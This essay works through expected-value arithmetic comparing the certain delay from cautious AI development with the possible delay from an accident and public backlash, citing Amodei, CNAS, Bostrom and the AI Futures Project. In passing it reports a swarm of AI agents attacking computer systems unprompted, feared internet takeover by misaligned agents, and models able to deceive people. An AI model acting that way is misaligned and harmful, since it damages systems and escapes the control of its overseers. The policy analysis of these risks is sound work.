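# Comparing the delay from cautious AI development with the delay from accidents and backlash

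## Two ways the benefits of AI could arrive late

Artificial intelligence (AI) may speed up medical research, raise incomes and take over much tedious work. It also carries risks, and companies, governments and researchers disagree about how fast to develop it, partly because they disagree about which pace would bring the benefits sooner. If all goes well, developers who spend longer testing and securing each AI model before they build or release the next will deliver the benefits later than developers who hurry. But hurrying can cause an accident, after which the public, lawmakers or the firms themselves may hold the technology back, so that the benefits come later still. The delay from caution is close to certain, while the delay from an accident may never happen but may be long if it does.

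These delays can be compared using two simplified paths of AI development. On the *fast path*, developers advance AI as quickly as they can, while on the *cautious path* they spend extra time on safety before each advance or release. The *certain delay* is the number of years by which the cautious path postpones the benefits even if nothing goes wrong. Each path describes the whole field rather than one company, because companies influence one another's speed. Bhardwaj's October 2026 opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* called the largest AI firms hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow.

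### The argument for speed

People die every day of diseases that medicine cannot yet cure. If AI will help researchers find cures, then delaying AI also delays the cures, and more people die in the meantime. Suppose that treatments found with AI would save a million lives a year. If extra caution were certain to delay those treatments by two years, the delay would lead to two million more deaths, whether or not the caution prevented anything.

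How much this matters depends on what AI can do for medicine. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, has made some of the largest claims. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. He added that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. For a patient in that position, a delay of a few years can be fatal. The essay still argues for slowing AI down, so Amodei accepts the main premise of the argument for speed but not its conclusion.

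His claim has varied in strength. In a June 2026 interview with Good Morning America (2026), he said that AI could cure "many" of the diseases that have long plagued humanity, but he set no date in the part the programme reported. He was much bolder in a clip that the blogger Reece (2026) transcribed in November in *Disease relics*, saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past", he thought in less than a decade. A disease becomes a relic only after treatments have passed trials, gone into production and reached patients in poor countries as well as rich ones, and faster research alone does not shorten all of those steps.

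Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf was asking whether the industry should regulate itself, but the same commercial interest also matters when the company predicts what its products will achieve.

Doubts about the size of the benefit matter less to this comparison than one might expect, though. If AI saved a hundred thousand lives a year instead of a million, a year's delay would lead to a tenth as many deaths, whether caution or an accident caused the delay. A larger forecast makes both kinds of delay worse by the same proportion, so it favors faster development only if that would bring the benefits sooner.

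### The reply from backlash

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in its commentary *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) that a single large disaster involving AI could cause the technology to lose public support and stall, as reactor accidents did with nuclear power. Such a disaster could occur in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology. The title refers to the 1986 explosion at a Soviet nuclear power station.

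The full text, published in the online journal Just Security, notes that most Americans are already more concerned than excited about AI and argues that a serious incident would turn opinion sharply against the technology. Lawmakers would respond with restrictive rules, which would slow innovation and "delay life-saving applications like drug discovery". This warning about regulation also answers the argument for speed, because the patients who would wait are the same ones that argument is meant to help. Someone who cares only about getting cures early could therefore still want some caution, a position that *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

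CNAS recommended light oversight and did not ask developers to slow down. It wanted government experts able to test advanced models, a central system for reporting AI incidents, and response plans that officials and companies agree on before a crisis. Measures like these might lower the risk of an accident with almost no delay, in which case there would be no need to choose between safety and speed. The choice is harder for safety work that takes months or years. The commentary is of limited help there, because CNAS explained how a disaster could delay AI but did not estimate the chance of a disaster or the number of years AI would lose to one.

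Estimating these delays requires narrower terms than "disaster" and "stall". An *accident* here is an event serious enough to set the technology back before its benefits arrive. It can be deliberate. An attack that criminals carry out with AI counts if people blame AI for it and act on that blame. *Backlash* is the reaction that then slows the technology, whether from the public, lawmakers, courts, investors, insurers or the AI firms themselves. The *setback* is the resulting delay in the benefits, and the *setback length* is that delay in years. A backlash may last longer than the setback it causes, because research can continue at a reduced speed during the backlash.

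Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

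Curi's reporting also suggests why an accident might not lead to a long delay. The planners assumed that Democrats in Congress would quickly try to shut AI down but would struggle to do so. Much of the economy now depends on building AI infrastructure. Anyone can already download open-weight models, whose developers have published the files needed to run them, and no law can easily recall those copies. According to Curi, most cybersecurity professionals think that only AI can defend against rogue AI, so an attack might increase demand for AI. However, a Democratic congressional aide recalled that the parties had worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID pandemic. An accident could therefore cause a lot of anger, but the setback to AI could be short or long.

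### Averaging over what might happen

An *expected value* puts a delay that is certain and a setback that is only possible on the same scale. It is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When the outcomes are delays, this sum is the expected delay.

Suppose a driver is low on fuel. Stopping at a filling station takes ten minutes. Driving on carries a 1 in 20 chance of running out, which would cause a delay of four hours, or 240 minutes. The expected delay from driving on is 240 ÷ 20 = 12 minutes, so stopping saves two minutes on average. Yet 19 out of 20 drivers who skip the station will arrive sooner than if they had stopped, and may conclude that stopping is a waste of time. The better choice depends on the chance of running out, which the driver has probably never measured. If it were 1 in 30, the expected delay from driving on would be eight minutes, and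 skipping the station would save two minutes on average.

The 12 minutes is an average over many trips, and no driver on this road is ever exactly that late. Humanity will develop advanced AI only once, and a person might reasonably accept a longer average delay to avoid the worst outcome. There is still a good reason to use the average when the concern is lives. If each year of delay leads to about the same number of deaths, the expected number of deaths is that number multiplied by the expected delay in years.

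### From a yearly risk to a probability

Fuel runs out on one particular trip, but an AI accident could come at any time in the years before the benefits arrive. The usual way to describe such a risk is a *hazard rate*: the chance of an accident per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. The comparison also needs the *accident probability*, the chance that a path produces an accident at some point before the benefits arrive. If the hazard rate stays constant, the conversion is

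accident probability = 1 − e^(−rate × time)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula comes from working out the chance that nothing happens. Cut the period into many short slices. The chance of getting through one slice safely is 1 minus the small risk in that slice, and the chance of getting through all of them is the product of these numbers. As the slices become shorter, the product approaches e^(−rate × time). Whatever remains is the chance of at least one accident.

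With a hazard rate of 0.05 per year and a ten-year wait, the chance of no accident is e^(−0.05 × 10), or about 61 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is about 39 percent. Adding ten yearly risks of 5 percent would give 50 percent, which is too high because it counts histories with accidents in several years more than once.

Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation, but the rate can change. Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents, programs that act on their own towards goals nobody intended, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. That kind of danger grows as models become more capable and shrinks as safeguards improve. When the rate changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rate × time. For example, two years at 0.10 followed by eight at 0.0375 also add up to 0.5, which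 gives the same 39 percent.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the choices of developers and governments determine how large the risk from AI is, and rejected the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. If he is right, the fast and cautious paths have different hazard rates. But a slower path also leaves more years in which an accident can happen, so caution reduces the total risk only if it lowers the hazard rate enough to make up for the extra years.

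Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. By the same formula, even odds of an accident within one year would correspond to a hazard rate of 0.69, which leaves only about a 3 percent chance of getting through five years without an accident. But the insiders in Curi's report gave no probabilities, and a "major event" would not necessarily set AI back.

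### Where the comparison stops

All of this applies to accidents that society survives. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, expects one such accident, an AI-powered attack on energy systems that brings down power grids or the world financial system for an extended period (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). "We could recover from it," he said, and he thought it would make world leaders pay attention. The cures would still arrive after such an event, but later.

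If AI killed everyone or permanently took control from humanity, the benefits would never arrive. Treating that outcome as a delay means choosing a number of years to stand for "never", and that choice determines the result. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe adds ten years to the expected delay if the catastrophe counts as a thousand lost years, and ten thousand years if it counts as a million. No evidence could favour one of these figures over the other. Extinction and permanent loss of control should therefore be considered separately from delays, and anyone who thinks them likely has a reason for caution that doesn't depend on how long setbacks last. An indefinite ban on the technology after an accident that society survived is a borderline case, but it belongs with the very long setbacks because a later generation could lift it.

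Even for survivable accidents, an estimate of the expected delay leaves out the direct harm. Amodei put the possible damage from a hijacked internet at hundreds of billions of dollars, and a long power failure would kill people in hospitals and homes. If caution does prevent accidents, leaving out this harm makes the cautious path look worse than it is.

Other considerations may point towards speed. Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and CNAS feared that a slowdown after an accident would let China overtake the United States. But Amodei also values the time a slower pace would give the public to deliberate about how to use AI, which is a benefit of delay itself. A finding that one path delivers cures sooner on average would be relevant to all these disputes but would not settle any of them.

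Amodei himself argues for slowing down mainly to prevent catastrophic harm, not to avoid backlash. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, so progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. Second, in an incident at OpenAI that summer, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. He thought more capable agents with the same disposition could have done catastrophic damage. He proposes *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development.

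Amodei has come close to making the backlash argument elsewhere. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes many of AI's benefits as seemingly inevitable "unless the risks derail everything". In the November 2026 clip, Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" would also have the "license to operate", because society would trust it to build the benefits. Reece called this the most compelling justification he had seen for Anthropic's approach, but doubted that trust would work that way. He wrote that too much doom and gloom would leave users trusting no AI company.

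## Writing the comparison down

Warnings like the one from CNAS usually don't include numbers. John Thornhill made the same argument in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026). Sample's *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (2026) reported a similar warning from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford. The Hindenburg was a German airship that burned in 1937, destroying public trust in airships. Wooldridge blamed commercial pressure, which pushes companies to release AI tools before anyone fully understands their flaws.

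Such a disaster could happen on either path. Whether going faster would delay AI on average depends on how much more likely it makes the disaster, how long the setback would last, and how much time the extra care would take. The formula relating these three quantities is a standard expected-value calculation, derived here from the definitions rather than taken from a published model of AI.

### From two averages to one inequality

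Let delay be measured in years from the date the benefits would arrive if developers took the fast path and had no accident. Let d be the certain delay from taking the cautious path, L the length of the setback from an accident, and p_F and p_C the probabilities of an accident on the fast and cautious paths. Assume for now that at most one accident happens and that it delays the benefits by L years on either path.

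On the fast path, the benefits arrive on time with probability 1 − p_F and L years late with probability p_F. The average is

expected delay on the fast path = p_F × L

On the cautious path, the benefits arrive d years late without an accident and d + L years late with one. The average is (1 − p_C) × d + p_C × (d + L), which simplifies to

expected delay on the cautious path = d + p_C × L

Caution delivers the benefits sooner on average if d + p_C × L is less than p_F × L. Subtracting p_C × L from both sides leaves

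d < (p_F − p_C) × L

The difference p_F − p_C is the *risk reduction*, written Δp: the part of the accident probability that caution removes. So caution wins when d < Δp × L, that is, when it costs less time than it saves on average. Dividing by Δp gives the *break-even setback*, the setback length at which both paths deliver the benefits equally soon on average:

break-even setback = d ÷ Δp

Suppose that caution delays AI by one year and lowers the probability of an accident from 0.3 to 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and the examples below also use them.) If an accident would set AI back ten years, the expected delay is 0.3 × 10 = 3 years on the fast path and 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 years on the cautious path, so the cautious path has the shorter delay. If an accident would set AI back only two years, the expected delays are 0.6 and 1.2 years, so the fast path has the shorter delay. The two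 paths have the same expected delay when the setback is 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 years.

| Setback length (years) | Expected delay, fast path | Expected delay, cautious path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

The fast path starts with a one-year lead. Each additional year of setback adds 0.3 years to the fast path's expected delay and 0.1 years to the cautious path's, which shortens the lead by 0.2 years. The lead disappears when the setback reaches five years.

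### What follows from the inequality

Caution can reduce the expected delay only if the setback it might prevent, L, is longer than the certain delay, d. This is true even when Δp is 1, meaning that an accident is certain on the fast path and impossible on the cautious one. For example, taking three extra years to avoid a two-year moratorium would bring the benefits at least a year later than the fast path would.

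A 90 percent chance of an accident is also not a reason for caution by itself, because only the risk that caution removes counts. If a year of extra care would lower that chance to 85 percent, the break-even setback is 20 years. If it would instead lower a 25 percent chance to 5 percent, the break-even setback is five years. The more dangerous technology has the weaker case for delay here, because most of its danger remains whatever developers do.

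Extra time lowers the risk only if people can learn about the harms without deploying the AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* explained this limit in discussing a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in which a slower rollout gives information about harms time to surface before the harms occur. If a flaw shows up only when millions of people use a system, waiting a year adds a year to d and does not change the accident probability.

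The risk reduction can even be negative, because a slower path leaves more years in which an accident can happen. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes the danger of using a model of a given capability, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which builds up with each gain in capability. The paper applies this distinction to catastrophic failure and loss of control, but it also makes sense for accidents that society survives. If all the danger came from models in use, at a constant hazard rate of 0.035 per year, the probability of an accident over ten years would be 29.5 percent. If caution stretched the wait to eleven years without lowering the rate, the probability would rise to 32 percent, and caution would increase the total expected delay no matter how long a setback an accident caused.

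The inequality also applies to each additional year of caution. If, in the example with a ten-year setback, a second year of care lowered the accident probability from 0.1 to 0.05, the expected delay would be 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 years. That is shorter than the 3 years of the fast path but longer than the 2 years expected with one year of care, so the second year adds more delay than it prevents. When an accident would set development back ten years, an extra year of caution has to lower the accident probability by at least ten percentage points to avoid increasing the expected delay.

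### Earlier versions of the trade-off

Project managers used the same arithmetic long before the current debate about AI. *Software Risk Management* (Boehm, 1991) defines "risk exposure" as the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause. Its example is a $20 million satellite experiment whose software has a 0.4 chance of containing an error that would destroy the experiment. Helping the programmers adopt better methods would lower that chance to 0.1 at no extra cost. Hiring a contractor to check the software independently would lower it to 0.04 and cost $500,000.

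With better methods alone, the expected loss is 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million. With the contractor, it is 0.04 × $20 million plus the $500,000 fee, or $1.3 million, so the contractor is worth hiring. The fee corresponds to d, the 0.06 reduction in probability to Δp, and the $20 million to L. The break-even loss is $500,000 ÷ 0.06, or about $8.3 million.

Boehm credited the contractor only with reducing the risk that remained after the free improvement. Had he measured from the original 0.4, the contractor would have seemed to remove 0.36, and the fee worth paying for any loss above $1.4 million. The same error is easy to make when assessing AI safety work. A slow safety programme should get credit only for removing risk that would remain after quick measures, such as the incident reporting CNAS recommended.

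He also worked out how far each estimate could move before the decision changed. The contractor would stop being the better choice if the fee rose above $1.2 million, for instance, or if the programmers could get their own error probability below 0.065. The AI example with a ten-year setback has similar thresholds. If only one number changes, caution stops being the better choice when the certain delay reaches two years, when p_F falls to 0.2, when p_C rises to 0.2, or when the setback length falls to five years. These thresholds are useful because nobody can measure the probabilities precisely. If the other three numbers are right, a reader needs to know only that the setback would last longer than five years to conclude that caution is the better choice.

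In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to delays in technology, but with a permanent loss in place of a setback. He argued that lowering the risk of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Under the inequality, this counts the loss as more than a billion years, since 0.01 × 1 billion is 10 million. Bostrom justified numbers of this size by the lifespan of galaxies, which is billions of years.

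That result depends on counting the people who could live in the distant future. Bostrom estimated that if only existing people count, and none of them will live to see humanity spread through space, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then add 0.4 years, or about five months, to each person's life expectancy. If advanced technology might let some of them live far longer, they have a strong reason to want it soon. So people who agree on the probabilities can still disagree about how fast to develop AI because they disagree about whose losses count.

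*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several later models that weigh the benefits of technology against the risk of catastrophe. In one of them, a 2021 model by Binder, the rule is to wait until the proportional rate at which safety improves has fallen to the level of the background risk. This is much like the rule for an extra year of caution. These models deal with extinction rather than a temporary setback, so their numbers cannot be used directly for L.

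### Adding terms

The basic inequality leaves out several things that could change the answer. Each can be added separately.

An accident may set AI back by a different number of years on each path. If L_F and L_C are the setback lengths on the fast and cautious paths, caution gives the shorter expected delay when d + p_C × L_C < p_F × L_F. Caution might then help even if it makes accidents no less likely. Suppose the accident probability is 0.3 on both paths, but preparation on the cautious path shortens the setback from ten years to six. The expected delay is 3 years on the fast path and 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 years on the cautious one. But after an accident on the cautious path, the public might conclude that no amount of care makes AI safe, and hold it back for longer. With the original probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, a twenty-year setback on the cautious path would bring its expected delay to 3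 years, the same as a ten-year setback on the fast path.

If more than one accident could happen before the benefits arrive, the expected number of accidents, n, replaces the accident probability, p. With a constant hazard rate, n is the rate multiplied by the time, and inverting the formula that converts rates into probabilities gives n = −ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.3 corresponds to 0.357 expected accidents, and 0.1 to 0.105. If each accident causes a ten-year setback, the expected delays become about 3.6 and 2.1 years, and the break-even setback falls from five years to four.

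This calculation assumes that every accident adds a full setback. A second accident during a moratorium might add much less, and the rules that follow a first accident may make another less likely. But a long setback also leaves more years for something else to go wrong. When the probabilities are small, the correction hardly matters because n and p are almost equal.

The cautious path also carries a risk of its own. An *overrun* is a slowdown meant to be short that lasts much longer than planned, or never ends. If q is the chance of an overrun and M is the number of years it adds beyond d, the cautious path gains a term q × M. With all three changes, caution delivers the benefits sooner on average when

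d + n_C × L_C + q × M < n_F × L_F

where n_F and n_C are the expected numbers of accidents on the two paths.

In the original one-accident example with a ten-year setback, a 10 percent chance of a five-year overrun adds half a year to the cautious path. Its expected delay is then 2.5 years, compared with 3 years for the other path, and the break-even setback rises to (1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.2 = 7.5 years. If the overrun would last ten years, the two paths tie at 3 years, so a fairly small chance of an overrun can cancel the advantage of caution. Estimating how often slowdowns overrun requires evidence.

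Bostrom warned that a pause presented as brief could become "a de facto permaban". If M were infinite, any chance of an overrun would outweigh everything else, and putting a number of years on extinction raises the same difficulty. A finite M, such as the time until a later government might lift the ban, keeps the comparison usable. A ban imposed because of an accident belongs in the setback length for whichever path the accident happened on, and including it in M as well would count it twice.

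### Whose delay counts

A year's delay for one company may not delay its customers if a rival offers the same product. The certain delay, the accident probabilities and the setback length must therefore all refer to the same group, whether that is one company, one country or the world.

Bostrom noted that when the leading developer pauses alone, the pause effectively ends once a competitor catches up, and that any lead is now a few months. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a rival that would deliver the same benefits. The leader is considering a year of extra care, with the same probabilities as before, and an accident would shut the leader down for ten years without affecting the rival. The extra care would cut the leader's expected delay from 3 years to 2. The world, however, can lose at most the six months until the rival delivers. Its expected delay is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 years if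 the leader hurries and 0.5 years if the leader takes the extra year. Caution is therefore better for the leader, but the world gets the benefits slightly later.

The result is different if a backlash hits the whole field. If an accident at any firm would set the world back ten years, the expected delay is 3 years when the leader hurries, assuming that the 0.3 covers accidents anywhere in the field. The leader's caution delays the benefits by half a year, so it brings them sooner overall only if it lowers the total accident probability from 0.3 to below 0.25. The leader's caution alone may not be enough, because a rival that keeps hurrying can still cause an accident. If the rival slows down too, the risk may fall much further, but caution then delays the benefits by the full year.

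The delay for one country can also differ from the delay for the world. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, an online forum post, argued that a major disaster caused by an AI lab would nearly shut down AI research. It cited the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and said that the regulation that followed made new American nuclear plants uneconomic. Several readers objected that AI research could continue in other countries or in secret. One expected the most advanced projects to be shut down and others eventually to take their place. On that view, the setback could be very long for the lab responsible, shorter for its country and shorter still for the world.

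Another commenter thought it entirely plausible that a disaster would speed up the arrival of advanced AI rather than delay it. If it did so on average, L would be negative, and the inequality could never favour caution.

The right group depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company's shareholders care about the company's delay, and a government worried about its lead over a rival state cares about the national one. For cures, the worldwide delay is usually the right one to use, since a drug discovered in one country can treat patients in another, though not always immediately. A setback can still be long when measured worldwide. Bostrom pointed out that a tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

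### Common mistakes

Most errors in this comparison come from leaving out a term or using the wrong quantity. Advocates of caution can easily assume that it removes all the risk. In the running example, that means setting p_C to zero, which lowers the break-even setback from 5 years to 3.3. For a four-year setback, caution then seems to have the shorter expected delay, at 1 year compared with 1.2 for speed. Including the remaining 10 percent risk raises the expected delay from caution to 1.4 years, which is longer than the delay from speed.

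Advocates of speed can make the opposite mistake and assume the fast path has no accidents. With a ten-year setback and the original probabilities, the expected delay is 3 years on the fast path and 2 on the cautious one. If AI would save a million lives a year, caution therefore saves a million lives on average. Leaving out accidents on the fast path makes a year of caution seem to lose a million lives instead. No setback length L could reverse that result, because L no longer appears in the calculation for the fast path.

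Using a firm's setback as the world's is also a mistake. If an accident would stop the responsible firm for ten years but delay the world's benefits by two, the correct comparison for the world is 0.6 years against 1.2, not 3 against 2. The length of a backlash can also overstate the setback it causes. Ten years at 60 percent of the normal rate of progress is a setback of four years, which is below break-even in this example, while a full ten-year setback would be well above it.

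The certain delay from a pause can also be shorter than the pause itself. In a simulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a twelve-month pause at the start of the modelled period delayed the end of that period by only 5.2 months. Computing power in the model keeps growing during the pause, so research resumes at a faster rate. If reducing the risk by 0.2 required a delay of 5.2 months instead of a year, the break-even setback would be about 2.2 years instead of five.

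## How much delay caution causes

The examples so far assumed a delay, d, of one year. Estimating d requires knowing what a safety measure delays. A *building delay* postpones the creation of a stronger AI model. A *release delay* keeps a finished model from its users. A *benefit delay* is the extra time before a cure, or whatever else people want from AI, reaches them. In the inequality, d is the benefit delay, but most published estimates concern the dates of AI models rather than cures.

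Anthropic delayed both the training and the release of new models in autumn 2026, according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable ones. Amodei, its CEO, said that no safety incident prompted the training delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors.

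The total delay can be shorter than the sum of the individual waits, because a company can test one model while it trains the next. If the testing takes three months, customers get the tested model three months late but may get its successor on time. But if the company's researchers need the tested model to build the successor, the successor will be three months late too. A short wait before internal use can therefore delay later models more than a longer wait before release.

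### From a later model to a later cure

Bostrom doubted that AI systems just short of human-level general ability would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments still have to pass trials and reach patients. But long trials don't by themselves reduce the effect of a delay in AI. If a six-year trial can't start until AI has found the treatment, delaying AI by a year also delays the end of the trial by a year. The treatment is delayed by less than a year only if it would have had to wait for something else anyway.

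Suppose that on the fast path AI finds a treatment for a slow brain disease in year 3. The trials need a blood test that shows early on whether patients are improving, and researchers working without AI will finish that test in year 3.75. The trials take six years, and making the drug and getting it to most patients takes another three. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Step | Fast path (year) | One year of caution (year) | Two years of caution (year) |
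|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the treatment | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Trials begin | 3.75 | 4 | 5 |
| Trials end | 9.75 | 10 | 11 |
| Most patients can get the drug | 12.75 | 13 | 14 |

One year of caution delays the drug's benefit by only three months, because on the fast path the drug would have spent nine months waiting for the blood test. A second year adds a full year, because the first has already used up those nine months of slack, and the total delay becomes 1.25 years. If the blood test also depended on AI, there would be no slack, and one year of caution would delay the benefit by a full year.

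Slow adoption can likewise keep a delay from affecting patients. If clinics in poorer countries could not store the drug before year 14, patients there would get it in year 14 in all three cases, so even two years of caution would not make them wait longer.

Slack also shortens the delay from an accident that stops AI research before AI has found the treatment. An estimate should therefore measure both d and L at the point when the benefit reaches people. In the running example, the probability of an accident is 0.3 on the fast path and 0.1 on the cautious path. If an accident would hold back AI research by S years, and S is longer than the slack, the drug's expected delay on the fast path is 0.3 × (S − 0.75) years. On the cautious path, which has already used up the slack, it is 0.25 + 0.1 × S years. The two are equal when S is about 2.4 years, which is less than half the five-year break-even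 point when every year of AI delay held back benefits by a year. Slack would not shorten the delay from a backlash that made patients refuse drugs designed by AI, because that backlash would come after the wait for the blood test.

### What current proposals would cost

Estimates of how long current proposals would delay building AI range from a few days to ten years, partly because "pacing" has no settled meaning. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thought it would be a blunder to halt AI development and resume later in a worse position. He saw more promise in choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change, but complained that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice.

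In September 2026, Amodei gave a target of "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He believed that even this much time could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers spent it on *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models at the time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do these things, so researchers can learn from them.

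His November essay proposed five principles for legislation. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Much of this work can happen alongside development, so it need not cause much delay unless an agency blocks a release or a training run.

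Amodei's "speed limit" is the only principle that specifies a number of days. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own version is much shorter, at 14 days.

The remaining principle would block models that reach certain levels of capability until safety and security catch up. Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable, but according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer instead of just slowing development. The delay from a threshold could range from almost nothing to years, depending on how quickly developers can satisfy the agency.

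Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expected a rule of this kind to do too little. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because the pressure to continue would be great, auditors would probably approve dangerous models on the basis of confusing arguments. The rule would then cause little delay, but it would also prevent few accidents. Westover also compared waiting for a dangerous model before slowing down to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge.

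Westover wrote for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and plans for advanced AI. Its members have also estimated how much several measures would delay AI capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the delay from the waiting periods and from Anthropic's postponed training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed capping the share of computing power that companies use for research to make AI more capable. That share is 64 percent in their example of a company's possible split. They estimated the effect of a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027.

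| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated building delay |
|---|---|---|
| One training run postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
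| 15 percent cap on computing power for capabilities | Runaway acceleration of AI progress | About 1 year |

Postponing the training run causes a delay of days rather than weeks because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated this delay. Continued growth in computing power also shortened the delay in the simulation described earlier. The 14-day wait causes more delay than the six-week postponement if the company repeats it for each new model.

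These figures all come from one organisation, and Lifland's are the middle of wide ranges. His estimate for the longer wait generously assumed that it would apply to every small improvement in a model. Still, judging by these figures, Amodei's speed limit would probably fall well short of the year or two he hoped for, unless the agency lengthened it or the capability thresholds added much more. The figures also measure delays to AI capabilities, not to cures. In the brain disease example, the nine months of slack would absorb even a five-month building delay.

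### Is a year or two enough?

Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He did not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, were only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than humans. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thought necessary, he concluded that it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

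The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, describes such an agreement. The United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, does not arrive until 2040. In a post announcing the scenario, also called *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put the date without the deal at 2030. That is a building delay of ten years, but the benefit delay could be much shorter. In the scenario, companies keep improving AI during the 2030s and the economy grows extremely fast, so people would get many of the benefits before superintelligence arrives.

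Besides his worry about authoritarian states, Amodei rejects a pause because he values the benefits of AI and believes it is possible to build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei has to believe that competent operation and moderate caution are enough, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front while setting an example.

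The disagreement about time is largely about how hard the safety problem is. If a year or two of work would solve most of it, further years of delay would remove little risk, but if it needs ten years, stopping after two might leave most of the risk in place. However, Lifland wants many years mainly to prevent extinction and permanent loss of control. Avoiding the survivable accidents that matter for this comparison might take much less time.

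Competition with China limits how long the United States can wait. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a few months' lead in research, and that a slowdown therefore looks feasible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, added that a US slowdown might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. If these arguments are right, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead in months suggests, although neither shows that it could do so alone for a decade.

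### When a pause lasts too long

The cautious path also carries a chance, q, of an overrun. This is one of fourteen ways Bostrom listed in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. Several of the others would cause delay without making AI safer. Badly designed rules could crowd out real safety work with paperwork. Development might continue in less cooperative countries, in secret or in the military. A pause would also leave the world exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, without more advanced AI to help defend against them. All of these effects reduce Δp in the inequality.

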